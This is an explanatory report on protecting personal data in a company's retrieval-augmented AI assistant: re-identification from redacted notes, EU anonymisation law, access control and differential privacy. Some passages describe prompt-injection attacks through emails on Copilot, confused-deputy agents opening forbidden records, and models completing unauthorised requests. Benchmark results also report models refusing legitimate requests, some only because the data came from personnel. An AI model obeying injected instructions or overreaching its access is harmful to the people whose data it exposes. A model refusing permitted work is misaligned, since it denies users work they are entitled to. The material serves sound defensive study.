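Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that deleting a list of identifiers cannot work for clinical notes now that language models can read them. A patient's life affects the diagnosis and hobbies in the notes as well as the address, so those details still give clues to the address after it is deleted. In their example, a note describes a pregnant patient who loves dressage, and a reader can infer that she is an adult who probably lives in a wealthy area.

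To test this, the New York University researchers collected 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of the university's hospitals and removed identifiers with Philter, the rule-based tool that Burkin also tested. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and whether the area was rich or poor, as well as the note's year and month, from the redacted text. The simulated attacker then looked up everyone in the patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best, this found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the 0.0091% achieved by always guessing the most common values.

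They also measured how well a model could predict the borough, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the redacted note and 82.8 from the original note, so removing the identifiers lowered the attacker's score by only 4.4 points.

Some of the signal in the redacted notes may come from place names that Philter missed, so the experiment doesn't fully separate weaknesses in the legal list from weaknesses in the tool. Jiang and colleagues also gave the attacker an advantage by assuming access to labelled notes for training and to the complete patient database. In other respects the attack was weak, because BERT is very small by current standards and the final step was a random draw. The researchers consider 0.34% conservative, and for a capable agent with web access it probably is.

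They calculate that the same rate would expose about 170 people in a public research collection the size of MIMIC-IV, which covers about 51,000 patients. A random pick is less likely to be right as the pool of similar people grows, so the rate would be lower across a whole country and higher in a small pool. At the cold store, an attacker who picks at random from the three absent team leaders is right a third of the time.

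### "Means reasonably likely to be used"

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats information as personal if someone could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used", rather than using a list. Under the EDPB draft, a means does not count if it is impossible, if it takes disproportionate time, money and labour, or if the law effectively prevents people from using it. The remaining chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero.

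Under the draft, data counts as anonymous if no combination of details in it is unique to one person, nobody can link a record in it to other data about the same person, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone from it. Data that fails any of these three technical criteria needs further analysis. Consistent pseudonyms make the first criterion hard to meet, because everything filed under one pseudonym counts as a single, very distinctive record.

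Several points in the draft bear directly on a company's index:

- An attack counts as successful even if it works against only one person in a large collection. A clean result from 100 trials therefore falls well short of showing that the index is anonymous.
- The attacker must have enough confidence in the answer to act on it. If a method gets one salary right but cannot tell whose, it does not count.
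- A ban in a contract is not a legal prohibition. A staff policy against identifying colleagues helps, but cannot replace technical protection.
- AI agents are likely to cut the time and cost of an attack further, so data holders should repeat their assessments periodically.

In one of the draft's examples, a research institute decides it can disregard patients' friends and relatives because they are very unlikely to obtain its table, even after a leak. The company cannot make this argument because its index is built for colleagues to search.

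The index also remains personal data for the company whatever the test shows, because the company keeps the original notes. A good result is evidence that the company has protected the data well, but the company must still comply with the GDPR.

### Pseudonymised data in the European courts and the Digital Omnibus

PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* describes a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymized data might not be personal for an outside recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying people. The case concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, which stepped in at the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The board later passed shareholders' comments, with pseudonyms in place of names, to the accounting firm Deloitte. The board's privacy statement did not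 mention this.

According to the EDPB draft, the board still lost on the duty to inform because the court judged that duty from the board's position when it collected the comments. The company could not use the ruling to avoid telling staff that an AI supplier receives their data. The ruling also would not help a supplier that merely hosts the model on the company's behalf, since under the draft that supplier is judged from the company's position.

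The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 to update a 2014 opinion, with comments open until 30 October, according to Covington's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Its separate guidelines on pseudonymisation have been in draft since January 2025, and Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* describes them as unfinished in February 2026.

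The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, included a revised definition of personal data. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the EU's data protection authorities objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

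The member states have sided with the authorities on the definition. Tar's *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (2026) describes a compromise text from early September 2026 that left the general definition unchanged but stated that pseudonymised data is not personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. A Council of the EU working paper proposes an Article 29a that would move the phrase about reasonably likely means from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation. The governments will next negotiate with the European Parliament,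 so the current definition still applies and the company should test against it.

### The motivated intruder

The ICO offers a more concrete test, which is whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. The intruder is a reasonably competent person who starts with no prior knowledge, wants to succeed, searches the internet, libraries and public records, and asks people who might know. The intruder has no specialist skills such as hacking and does not commit crimes to get information.

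An agent with web search now gives almost anyone the persistence and research skills of the test's intruder, so a company that last tested its redaction with a human volunteer and a search engine should test it again. The thief with a stolen password in the company's attacker table knows about as much as this intruder but is willing to break the law. The cold-store colleague differs in knowing all 60 team leaders by sight, so the company needs to run both attacks and report the results separately.

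## Adding access control: what it stops and what it leaves open

Redaction changes a document's text for every reader, whereas access control keeps the text intact and determines who may retrieve it. With access control, the company could keep the original health note in its index, including the patient's name. The occupational-health nurse could then search for a patient by name, while a curious colleague could not retrieve even a redacted copy.

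### Roles, attributes and passages

The simplest kind of permission is a list, attached to each document, of the people who may open it. Such lists are hard to maintain when 12,000 staff keep changing jobs. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, describe the usual alternative, role-based access control. An administrator gives each user one or more roles, such as nurse or shift planner, and gives each role a set of documents. User u may then read

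acc(u) = the union of docs(r) over every role r that u holds.

A user can read every document that any of their roles permits, so each extra role can only add documents. An employee who moves from personnel to the warehouse and keeps the old role can read both departments' files.

Attribute-based access control compares properties of the user (such as team or site), the document and the circumstances. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes free software from Red Hat that works this way. By default, it lets people read a document if they own it or their attributes match the document's, and refuses all other requests. A rule based on site could open a cold-store memo to the 600 people who work at that site without anyone creating a role for them.

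An index stores passages, so every passage needs a copy of its document's permissions. The company could also set different permissions within one document, putting the return date in a passage that shift planners can read and the diagnosis in another that only the health team can read. Mu and colleagues describe newer systems that edit each retrieved document to remove whatever the user may not see. These systems combine redaction with access control, but they still depend on a tool recognising the sensitive words.

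### Filtering before the search or after it

Search software ranks passages by how well they match a question, regardless of who may read them. Arceo and Narsing tested a system that several customers or departments could share. Without permission checks, 98–100% of their test questions retrieved someone else's data. Adding the checks reduced this to zero, with negligible delay.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to add the checks.

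| Design | Main cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label each passage and search only those the user may read | A change of policy can mean relabelling many passages | Wrong or outdated labels |
| Build a separate index for each group of readers | Shared documents take up space in several indexes | The number of indexes grows quickly as groups overlap |
| Search everything, then drop what the user may not read | The search has to fetch many extra passages | One faulty filter lets restricted text through |

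Filtering after the search is the easiest method to build, but it can leave users with too few results. Suppose a shift planner is allowed to read 1% of the passages and the search returns the best ten. If permission is unrelated to the topic, an average of 0.1 passages will remain after filtering. To leave ten on average, the search would have to return about 1,000.

Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, call this multiplier the inflation factor, λ. It is the number of passages in the index divided by the number that the role may read, here 100. They also fitted a formula to search times on their own computer,

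time = 0.0821 log₂ N + 0.1159 e + 2.311,

where N is the number of stored passages and e the number of candidates the search keeps, normally 100. For a role that may read 100,000 of a million passages, λ is 10, so e rises to 1,000. The formula gives about 120 for the shared index and 15 for an index containing only the permitted passages, so the shared index is nearly eight times slower.

Separate indexes avoid this delay but use far more storage. One index per role took 5 to 15 times as much space as a single index in Han and colleagues' three collections, and 27 times as much in tests by Zhong and colleagues. Both groups therefore designed compromises that duplicate only some of the data. Zhong and colleagues' system, HoneyBee, was up to six times faster than a shared index with a filter and used 1.4 times the storage. Han and colleagues report that their system, VEDA, was on average 9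 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee with 10% extra storage. They generated the permissions for their tests artificially, so speeds may differ with a real company's permissions.

Checking permissions after ranking loses few permitted items if few forbidden items compete for places. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) tested an assistant's stored memory and found as many permitted items by checking after ranking as by checking before it. The later check covered 20 places in the ranking, and forbidden items never filled them. With no check, forbidden items reached 82% of the texts that the software assembled for the model.

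Researchers disagree about how secure late filtering is. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 118 studies of RAG defences, cites a test in which late filtering exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing consider it secure, though more likely to miss permitted passages. The two sources probably define exposure differently. With late filtering, restricted passages leave the database, but a working filter removes them before they reach the model. If the filter fails, nothing else stops them, so a company with health notes should filter before or during the search.

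The review by Liu and colleagues also suggests keeping the rules simple. In one study, an AI filter that judged what each role should see scored 0.89 on a measure combining precision and recall, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a fixed filter.

### The curious colleague and the analyst

Suppose the company restricts passage A to the health team and filters before it searches. A cold-store colleague asks why the team leader is away. The agent can find the project minutes, the newsletter and the staff directory, so the colleague may learn who heads the labelling project and that a deputy is covering. The agent cannot find the diagnosis, because no passage open to the colleague contains it. Unlike redaction, this protection works no matter how much the colleague knows about the cold store.

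Access control also hides whether a note exists, which redaction barely does. If a manager's account cannot reach the grievance files, the assistant should answer the manager's detailed questions about a draft grievance the same way whether or not the employee submitted it, as long as it doesn't give a special refusal for restricted files.

Suppose an analyst studies sickness absence. The health team would never show the analyst the original note, but it shares the redacted notes because they contain no names. The analyst, who can read passages B and C like anyone else, asks the assistant whether long absences have delayed any projects. The assistant retrieves all three passages and the staff directory, and its answer may put the team leader's name next to the treatment for alcohol dependence, even though every permission check worked correctly.

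The analyst has access only because the company redacted the note. Suppose 300 analysts and managers receive the redacted notes, and 2% of them work out whom passage A describes. Six people then know a diagnosis they would not have learned if the company had kept the original within the health team. If all 300 could already read the original, redaction would have reduced that number to six. Redaction protects the team leader if the same people read the note as before, but it can do harm if the company uses it as a reason to give more people access. AOL and Netflix made this mistake on a larger scale when they published records because the names were gone.

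A safer starting point is to give the redacted note the same permissions as the original and require a reason for each exception. The analyst probably needs only counts of absences by site and cause, with small groups left out. The company could also give analysts a separate assistant that searches only the redacted notes, so it couldn't combine them with project files. An analyst could still open the newsletter in another window.

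Researchers have paid little attention to attackers who are authorised users. Only 16 of the 118 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed considered them.

### Files that too many people can open

Access control enforces the permissions a company has set, even careless ones. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a report in Fortune, describes a fictional sketch about a real weakness, in which Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, tells an employee that her job will end in February. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot shows people only data they already have permission to view. Many employees have permission to view far more than anyone intended, through sites open to the whole company, public links and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. Microsoft calls this oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

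Before AI assistants, a badly protected file was often safe because finding it took hours, but an agent removes that obstacle. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells monitoring for AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the problem, told Fortune that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. The article gives no count. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched "staggering". Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey by CoreView, another software vendor, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential data.

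Software errors can also override correct settings. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise emails marked confidential, despite policies meant to block this. The emails were in users' own sent and draft folders, so the error did not show people their colleagues' mail. Microsoft said it had addressed the problem.

Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or document so that a victim's assistant, on retrieving it, sends out data the victim is allowed to read. In June 2025, Fortune reported what researchers called the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, which needs no action from the victim. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw that could have allowed theft after a single click. The latest report, *Hackers build zero-click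 attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), covers three similar methods, together named ReLeak. Access control does little against these attacks because the assistant acts for someone entitled to the data. Redaction does help, as it does against an outsider who copies passages out of the index.

### Stale copies and summaries

An index holds copies of documents, and those copies can keep old permissions after the originals' permissions change. If the health team withdraws the analyst's access to a folder, the assistant may keep using its contents to answer the analyst's questions until the software updates the index. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which Copilot exposed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

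Deleting a passage from the index may not remove it either. Many vector databases only mark an embedding as deleted and leave it in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that an attacker with the file can rebuild text from such embeddings. It proposes encrypting each user's embeddings and destroying the key when that user asks for deletion. The attack recovered almost nothing from clinical notes, even without encryption, but Liu and colleagues attribute this to a tool that handled medical language badly, so hospitals should not rely on this result.

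Summaries cause a different problem because they may not keep the permissions of their sources. If the nurse asks the assistant for an overview of this month's cases and saves it in a shared folder, the new file normally takes the folder's permissions instead of those of the health notes. Answers in a shared channel can cause the same problem without creating a file. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* points out that agents answering in these channels often check permissions when they retrieve data but do not check who will see the answer.

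A sensible rule is to let people read a summary only if they may read every document behind it. Only the health team could then read a summary of the original health note and the project minutes. But the analyst may read the redacted note, the minutes and the newsletter, so the rule would let the analyst read a summary of all three, even though that summary is more sensitive than any one of them.

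### An assistant with more rights than its user

Some agents search with their own account instead of the user's. That account needs wide access because the agent serves many people, so the agent has to decide what each person may see. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests how well agents handle this, using 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair make the same request, but a record elsewhere in the system makes it permissible in only one. An agent passes a pair only if it does the permitted task and causes no harm in the forbidden one. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the pairs.

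Most violations happened before the agent reached a decision. In one example, an agent has to pay an invoice to a new recipient whom the company must first verify. While checking, the agent opens the recipient's confidential bank record. It then finds that verification failed and correctly refuses to pay, but it has already read a record it should not have opened. Such early reading made up 78.3% of violations in the forbidden cases, while wrong decisions after gathering enough evidence made up 9.3%. At the company, an agent might open the health note to find out whether the shift planner may see it. The diagnosis would then be in the agent's working memory, even if it refused the planner's request.

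Two Gemini 4 configurations read protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases, while two GPT-6.2 configurations refused 31.8–45.2% of legitimate requests. Zhao and Lin chose the tasks partly because they were hard for models, so these rates overstate how often agents fail in ordinary office work. On a separate set of 12 tasks with restricted records, pass rates ranged from 30.6% to 86.1% across models, and naming the checks to perform raised every model's rate to at least 97.2%.

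*SudoBench* (2026) found that telling models about users' permissions helps but does not solve the problem. It tested models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one unauthorised. Without permission information, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. Even with it, Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorised requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more cautious but completed only 60% of authorised ones. Some models refused requests just because the data came from the personnel department, and a model that did this would be useless to the nurse.

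*Privacy Conductor* (2026) concludes that a language model should not decide who may receive a document. Its design puts a fixed check in front of the model. The check doesn't depend on how the request is worded, so no phrasing can get past it. The simplest way for the company to do this is to have the agent search with the user's permissions. Instructions to the model can then serve as a second safeguard.

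### Rules that depend on what someone has already read

Ordinary permissions treat each passage separately, so they cannot stop the analyst from reading A and then B and C. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), David Brewer and Michael Nash proposed a rule for financial consultants that bases access on what each consultant has already read. The rule groups competing companies together, and a consultant may start with any company in a group. After reading one bank's confidential files, the consultant may not open a rival bank's, but may still open an oil company's. A second rule restricts writing, so that the consultant cannot copy the first bank's secrets into the oil company's files, where a colleague who advises the rival bank could read them.

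The company could treat health notes and project files as competitors in this sense. Once the analyst had retrieved passage A, the assistant would not fetch the minutes or the newsletter. This would break the chain that led to the team leader's name, but it would also keep the analyst from reading ordinary staff news.

Brewer and Nash's version would not have applied to passage A, because it lets anyone read "sanitized" information, in which the company's identity is disguised. It assumes that the disguise works, which may not be true of a redacted index.

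Someone must also decide in advance which documents conflict. An index of 100,000 documents contains about five billion pairs and 167 trillion sets of three, and revealing the team leader's secret takes three passages and a directory. Broad categories make the job manageable but block a lot of harmless work. Defences in which several agents share their query history have the same weakness if they rely on a list of sensitive combinations.

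The rule also covers only reading that the system records, so an analyst who read the newsletter on paper last month can still retrieve passage A today. As with query auditing, two analysts can also split the reading between them. Applying the rule to the whole department instead would let one person's search lock everyone else out of the project files.

### Limits on the number of questions

A limit on searches works best against someone who wants to copy the whole index. Suppose each user may run 20 searches a day and each search returns five passages. One account can collect at most 100 passages a day, so copying an index of 500,000 passages would take at least 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. Ten people working together would need at least 500 days. The limit has to count searches rather than questions, because an agent may run many searches to answer one question.

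A limit does far less to protect a single secret. The shift planner's agent found the team leader's name in four searches, well within any limit that would let people do their jobs. Liu and colleagues built a guard that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. It cut word-for-word copying to zero but let through answers in the model's own words. An attacker who could ask three questions, choosing each after seeing the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using the small open model Qwen3-8B.

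Users can also pool their search allowances or use answers that somebody else collected. Arzanipour and colleagues' threat model includes an informed attacker who may already have some of the system's earlier outputs. For example, a contractor could get a colleague's saved answers without using any of their own searches.

A shared count across all 12,000 staff would detect some of this pooling, but it could not include what people know from elsewhere. Suppose an analyst mentions to a friend at the cold store that one of the site's team leaders is in treatment for alcohol dependence. The friend knows which three team leaders are away, and that one is on parental leave and another has a broken leg. The friend can then work out that the third is the one in treatment, without asking the assistant anything.

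## Adding differential privacy: what it guarantees and what it costs

The friend at the cold store could identify the team leader without a search, just by knowing who was away. Permissions and search limits cannot account for such knowledge. Differential privacy can, because it limits how much any one record can change a system's output, whatever the reader already knows. Dwork proposed it in response to her own impossibility proof.

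### The definition

Let M be a program that makes random choices while it works, such as one that counts people and adds a random error. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. For example, D might contain the team leader's health note while D′ does not. Pr is a probability over the program's random choices, and S can be any outcome, such as an answer that mentions alcohol dependence. ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely the note can make that outcome. With ε = 0 the note makes no difference, and with ε = 1 it can multiply the probability by at most e, about 2.7.

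δ (delta) allows for a small chance that this limit fails, and δ needs to be very small. Suppose each of the company's 12,000 employees had a health note, and a program published each note in full with a probability of one in 1,000. The program would satisfy the definition with δ = 0.001, yet it would expose about 12 employees.

The simplest use of differential privacy is counting. Suppose 140 employees are in treatment for alcohol dependence. Adding or removing one person changes the count by one, so the program adds a random error drawn from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1, the error is three or less about 95% of the time. A manager who sees 141 learns roughly how many people are in treatment but cannot tell whether the team leader is one of them.

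### What ε means for a suspicion

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, turns the definition into a limit on what a reader can come to believe. When δ is zero,

odds afterwards ≤ e^ε × odds before.

Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 1% chance that the index holds an alcohol-treatment note on the team leader, or odds of 1 to 99. After an answer with ε = 1, the odds are at most 2.718 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. The probability also cannot fall below about 0.4%, so the colleague cannot use the answer to rule out the note. These limits assume that the rest of the index would be the same with or without the note.

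| ε | Odds can grow by a factor of | A 1% suspicion can reach | A 33% suspicion can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 36% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 58% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 79% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.99% |

Many experiments on private retrieval use an ε of about 10. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of such systems, found no justification for this value based on real use and concluded that it reflects where the methods start to be useful.

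### How the guarantee wears out

Each answer uses up some of the protection. Under basic composition the budgets add up, so 20 answers with ε = 1 each satisfy only ε = 20 together. At that level a 1% suspicion could rise to more than 99.9999%. More careful accounting helps a little when ε is small. Zhang calculates that, under the best general bound, 100 answers at ε = 1 come to about 83.5 instead of 100, but from ε = 3 upwards the improvement almost disappears. As with query auditing, the total has to cover all users together, and an agent that queries the system 20 times for one question uses the budget of 20 answers.

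This is why an error of two or three can protect people in a single count but fail completely against Dinur and Nissim's attack, which uses thousands of questions. To release 100 counts within a total budget of ε = 1, the company would have to limit each one to ε = 0.01. The errors would then often exceed 100, making a count useless when the true number is 140.

The guarantee also weakens when a person appears in several documents, because most private retrieval systems protect one document at a time. If the index holds eight documents about the team leader, such as the health note, rotas, training records and minutes, their ε values add up. A system with ε = 1 per document then gives the person only ε = 8, and a 1% suspicion can rise to about 97%. For a patient with 20 records and a system with ε = 10, Zhang gets a combined ε of 200. The δ grows even faster. With ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001, two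 documents are enough to push δ above 2, and since no probability exceeds 1, the formula then gives no guarantee.

*RAG with Differential Privacy* (Grislain, 2024) suggests merging everything about one person into a single document. The company would have to do this before redaction, because redaction replaces every name with [PERSON] and nobody can then tell which documents are about the same person. Meeting minutes that mention six people don't fit this scheme.

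### Rewriting documents before indexing

The company could apply differential privacy once to each document, by having software rewrite it with random changes before indexing. Researchers call this local differential privacy. The standard is demanding because it treats any two texts as neighbours, so ideally a reader of the rewritten health note could hardly tell whether the original was a health note or a canteen menu.

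One method, DP-Prompt, uses a language model to paraphrase the text. At each step the model scores the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software clips the scores to a fixed range to limit the gaps between them, then picks a token at random, favouring high scores. A higher temperature, T, makes the choice more random. If the scores run from 0 to 1, each token has ε = 2/T. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) used temperatures between 1.25 and 1.75, so ε was between 1.14 and 1.6 per token. These values add up, so a 100-token note has a total ε between 114 and 160, which is a much weaker guarantee.

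Other rewriting experiments use an ε of 50 to 250 per word. Even at 50, the formal guarantee offers almost no protection, because a single word could multiply the odds that a suspicion is true by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, enough to turn a one-in-a-billion suspicion into near-certainty.

The formula gives only an upper limit, though, and the real leak may be much smaller. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, tested this by giving an attacker a rewritten text and several possible originals, and asking which was the source. Methods with similar values of ε differed widely in how easily the attacker could identify the source. One original was a short product review ending with a plea not to share the writer's name. At ε = 1,000, DP-Prompt returned it almost word for word, while an older method produced a string of unrelated words. At ε = 10, DP-Prompt's output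 was gibberish too.

Other methods show the same kind of jump. One sample in *DP-BART for Privatized Text Rewriting under Local Differential Privacy* (2023) is a comment that a product slowed a game slightly but was worth it. The method returned a close paraphrase at ε = 2,500 and a remark about the time of year at ε = 1,000. A company that wants readable files would have to choose a privacy budget so high that the formal limit is meaningless.

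Even so, the noise seems to help protect privacy. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) compares noisy rewriting with a noise-free method in which a language model replaces each sentence with a new one that fits the surrounding text. The noise-free method kept the text more useful, but it did not beat the strong protection of the noisy methods in privacy tests. How the software adds noise also matters. *DP-Rewrite* (2022) cites earlier work showing that changing a text word by word does not protect it against attacks.

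As with AURA's rewriting, the company's assistant would present altered details as fact. In Xin and colleagues' test, rewriting without noise removed more than a quarter of what the documents contributed, and noise at an ε low enough to protect privacy meaningfully would remove far more.

### Writing an artificial collection

Another approach is to use the privacy budget once, to create an artificial collection that resembles the real one, and to index only that. Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) do this in stages in *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. A language model picks keywords from every document, and the software counts them, adds noise to the counts, and groups documents that share a frequent keyword. It then drops documents that differ too much from the rest of their group.

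The model then rephrases all the documents in a group into one new text. For each word, it scores the possible next words once per document. The software clips these scores, adds them up and picks a word at random, favouring those with high totals. A diagnosis that 80 documents share tends to appear in the new text, while a patient's name that appears in only one document rarely does. Users can then ask any number of questions without further privacy loss, because the system no longer reads the originals.

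Mori and colleagues tested this on medical records about invented diseases, which models could not have learned about in training. Three small models answered 85% to 87% of 1,000 questions correctly with the original records and 61% to 67% with the artificial collection (total ε = 10). When asked 100 questions designed to extract patients' names, the system revealed 81 to 90 full names with the original records and about one with the artificial collection.

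However, the collection becomes outdated when documents change. The company then has to regenerate the affected parts, which uses more of the privacy budget for any original that the software rereads.

### Adding noise while the assistant writes

The assistant can also keep the original documents and add noise as it forms each answer. Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, do this by having many copies of a language model vote on every word. With 50 voters, the method works as follows:

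1. The search finds the 50 most relevant passages, and the software deals them out at random, one to each copy of the model.
2. Each copy reads the question, its own passage and the answer so far, and votes for the next word.
3. Another copy, which has no passage, also proposes a word.
4. The software counts how many voters agree with that proposal and checks whether they are about half or more, with noise added to both the count and the threshold. If they are, it uses the proposed word at no cost to the budget.
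5. If not, the voters must know something from the documents. The software adds noise to the vote totals and uses the word that comes out on top, which spends part of the budget.
6. This repeats until the answer is complete or the budget runs out.

Each passage goes to a single voter, so replacing one document changes at most one of the 50 votes. The method protects documents by adding enough noise to hide a difference of one vote, but the noise is too small to overturn a clear majority.

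The fourth step saves privacy budget. In an earlier version, every word used some of the budget. When Koga and colleagues asked that version what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the answer stopped after "The Great Gatsby is a" because the whole budget had been used up on words that a model could have written without any documents.

They tested both versions on 100 trivia questions with a small model. The table gives the best result at each budget.

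| ε per answer | Correct when every word costs budget | Correct when agreed words are free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 49% | 57% |
| 20 | 51% | 60% |
| 40 | 51% | 61% |

Across several models, the better version mostly beat a model with no documents once ε reached 10. That ε covers only one answer, so 100 answers add up to an ε of 1,000. Koga and colleagues also left out questions with fewer than 20 relevant documents, because they expected methods of this kind to fail on them. The voting also slows answers down. In a later test by other researchers, an answer took 259 seconds, compared with about eight for an ordinary assistant.

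Other designs use the privacy budget on something smaller than a whole answer. In *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model draft one answer per document, release only the most frequent keywords, and write the final answer from those. This began to improve on answering without documents at about ε = 2, but the gains were small. In one test, the score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 21.7 without documents to 22.6 at ε = 2 and 25.2 at ε = 8.

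These guarantees cover only the answer. Many assistants also list their sources, and Zhang points out that this breaks the guarantee. A document that is not in the index can never appear in the list, so differential privacy allows an indexed document to appear with probability at most δ. An assistant that always lists the health note when it uses the note far exceeds that limit.

Adding noise only to the search has a similar weakness, because the model still computes its answer from the original text of the chosen passages. If the search picks the health note, nothing in this design stops the model from repeating the diagnosis. Arzanipour and colleagues propose adding random errors to the relevance scores. They argue that the answer is then private as well, because nothing computed from a private result can leak more than the result did. But the model computes the answer from the text of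 the passages, not only from the search result.

### A separate budget for each document

The total of 1,000 for 100 answers applies if every answer could draw on every document, but most documents are relevant to very few questions. *Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each document its own privacy budget. A question uses some of a document's budget only when the document's relevance to it passes a threshold, and the system stops using the document once its budget is gone. In the paper's main tests, each document's budget was enough for one question.

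With this accounting, Wu and colleagues' system answered 100 questions within a total ε of 10 and usually outperformed a model without documents. Applying Koga and colleagues' method to each question separately required a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well. Wu and colleagues also ran an attack that asks 30 questions to find out whether a particular medical conversation is in the collection. Its AUC was about 0.6 against an unprotected system and about 0.5, equivalent to guessing, against theirs.

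The drawback is that popular documents soon become unavailable. Zhang calculates that if a document matches one question in 100 and can be used only once, it has an even chance of being used up after about 70 questions. If it matches one in four, that takes fewer than three. At the company, half the staff may ask about the spring launch in the same week, and the launch plan would be used up on the first morning. The system can reuse earlier answers without further privacy loss, so someone who repeats a question could get the old answer, but a new question about the launch would be answered without the plan.

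### When only one document has the answer

A system that hides the effect of any one document cannot reliably answer a question whose answer is in only one document. Suppose the health note is the only document that gives the team leader's return date, and without it the assistant would have a 0.4% chance of guessing the right day out of 250 working days. With the note in the index and ε = 1, the privacy guarantee limits the chance of a correct answer to at most 2.7 times that, or about 1.1%, so the shift planner would almost always get a wrong date.

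At ε = 10 the formula no longer rules out a correct answer, but the voting method would still fail, because only one voter in 50 would have received the note. Grislain's method, which also combines the model's predictions from separate documents, was reasonably accurate only when about 100 documents contained the same information. Mori and colleagues used Grislain's method and their own artificial collection on the invented diseases to measure how accuracy depended on the number of documents containing the same information.

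| Documents that name the disease | Grislain's method | Artificial collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 30 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 30–60 | 14% | 26% |
| 60–90 | 42% | 64% |
| 90–120 | 63% | 72% |
| 120–150 | 81% | 76% |
| More than 150 | 75% | 79% |

Mori and colleagues consider the failure on rare diseases reasonable, because reliable answers would reveal that a patient with the disease exists. In a company, though, many ordinary questions, such as who approved an invoice or when a particular person returns to work, have their answer in a single document.

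For questions about groups, though, the analyst who studies sickness absence could receive a table of absences by site and cause, with noise added to every cell. If each person appears in only one cell, releasing the whole table weakens the privacy guarantee no more than releasing a single count. The company-wide figure of 140 would be off by about three, which hardly matters, but the cell for cold-store team leaders would be mostly noise, so the analyst would have no diagnosis to mention to a friend there.

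The nurse and the shift planner need facts about one person, so for them the company still has to rely on permissions.

### Is a formal guarantee more than the company needs?

Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, argue that differential privacy "may be an overkill" for stopping the attacks people actually use. They propose a much less demanding defence, which multiplies every embedding by the same secret matrix of random numbers, shortening each one from, for example, 2,048 numbers to 100. Distances between embeddings stay roughly the same, so the search still finds relevant passages. However, it sometimes returns a close neighbour instead of the best match, so an attacker seeking one particular passage may get a different one.

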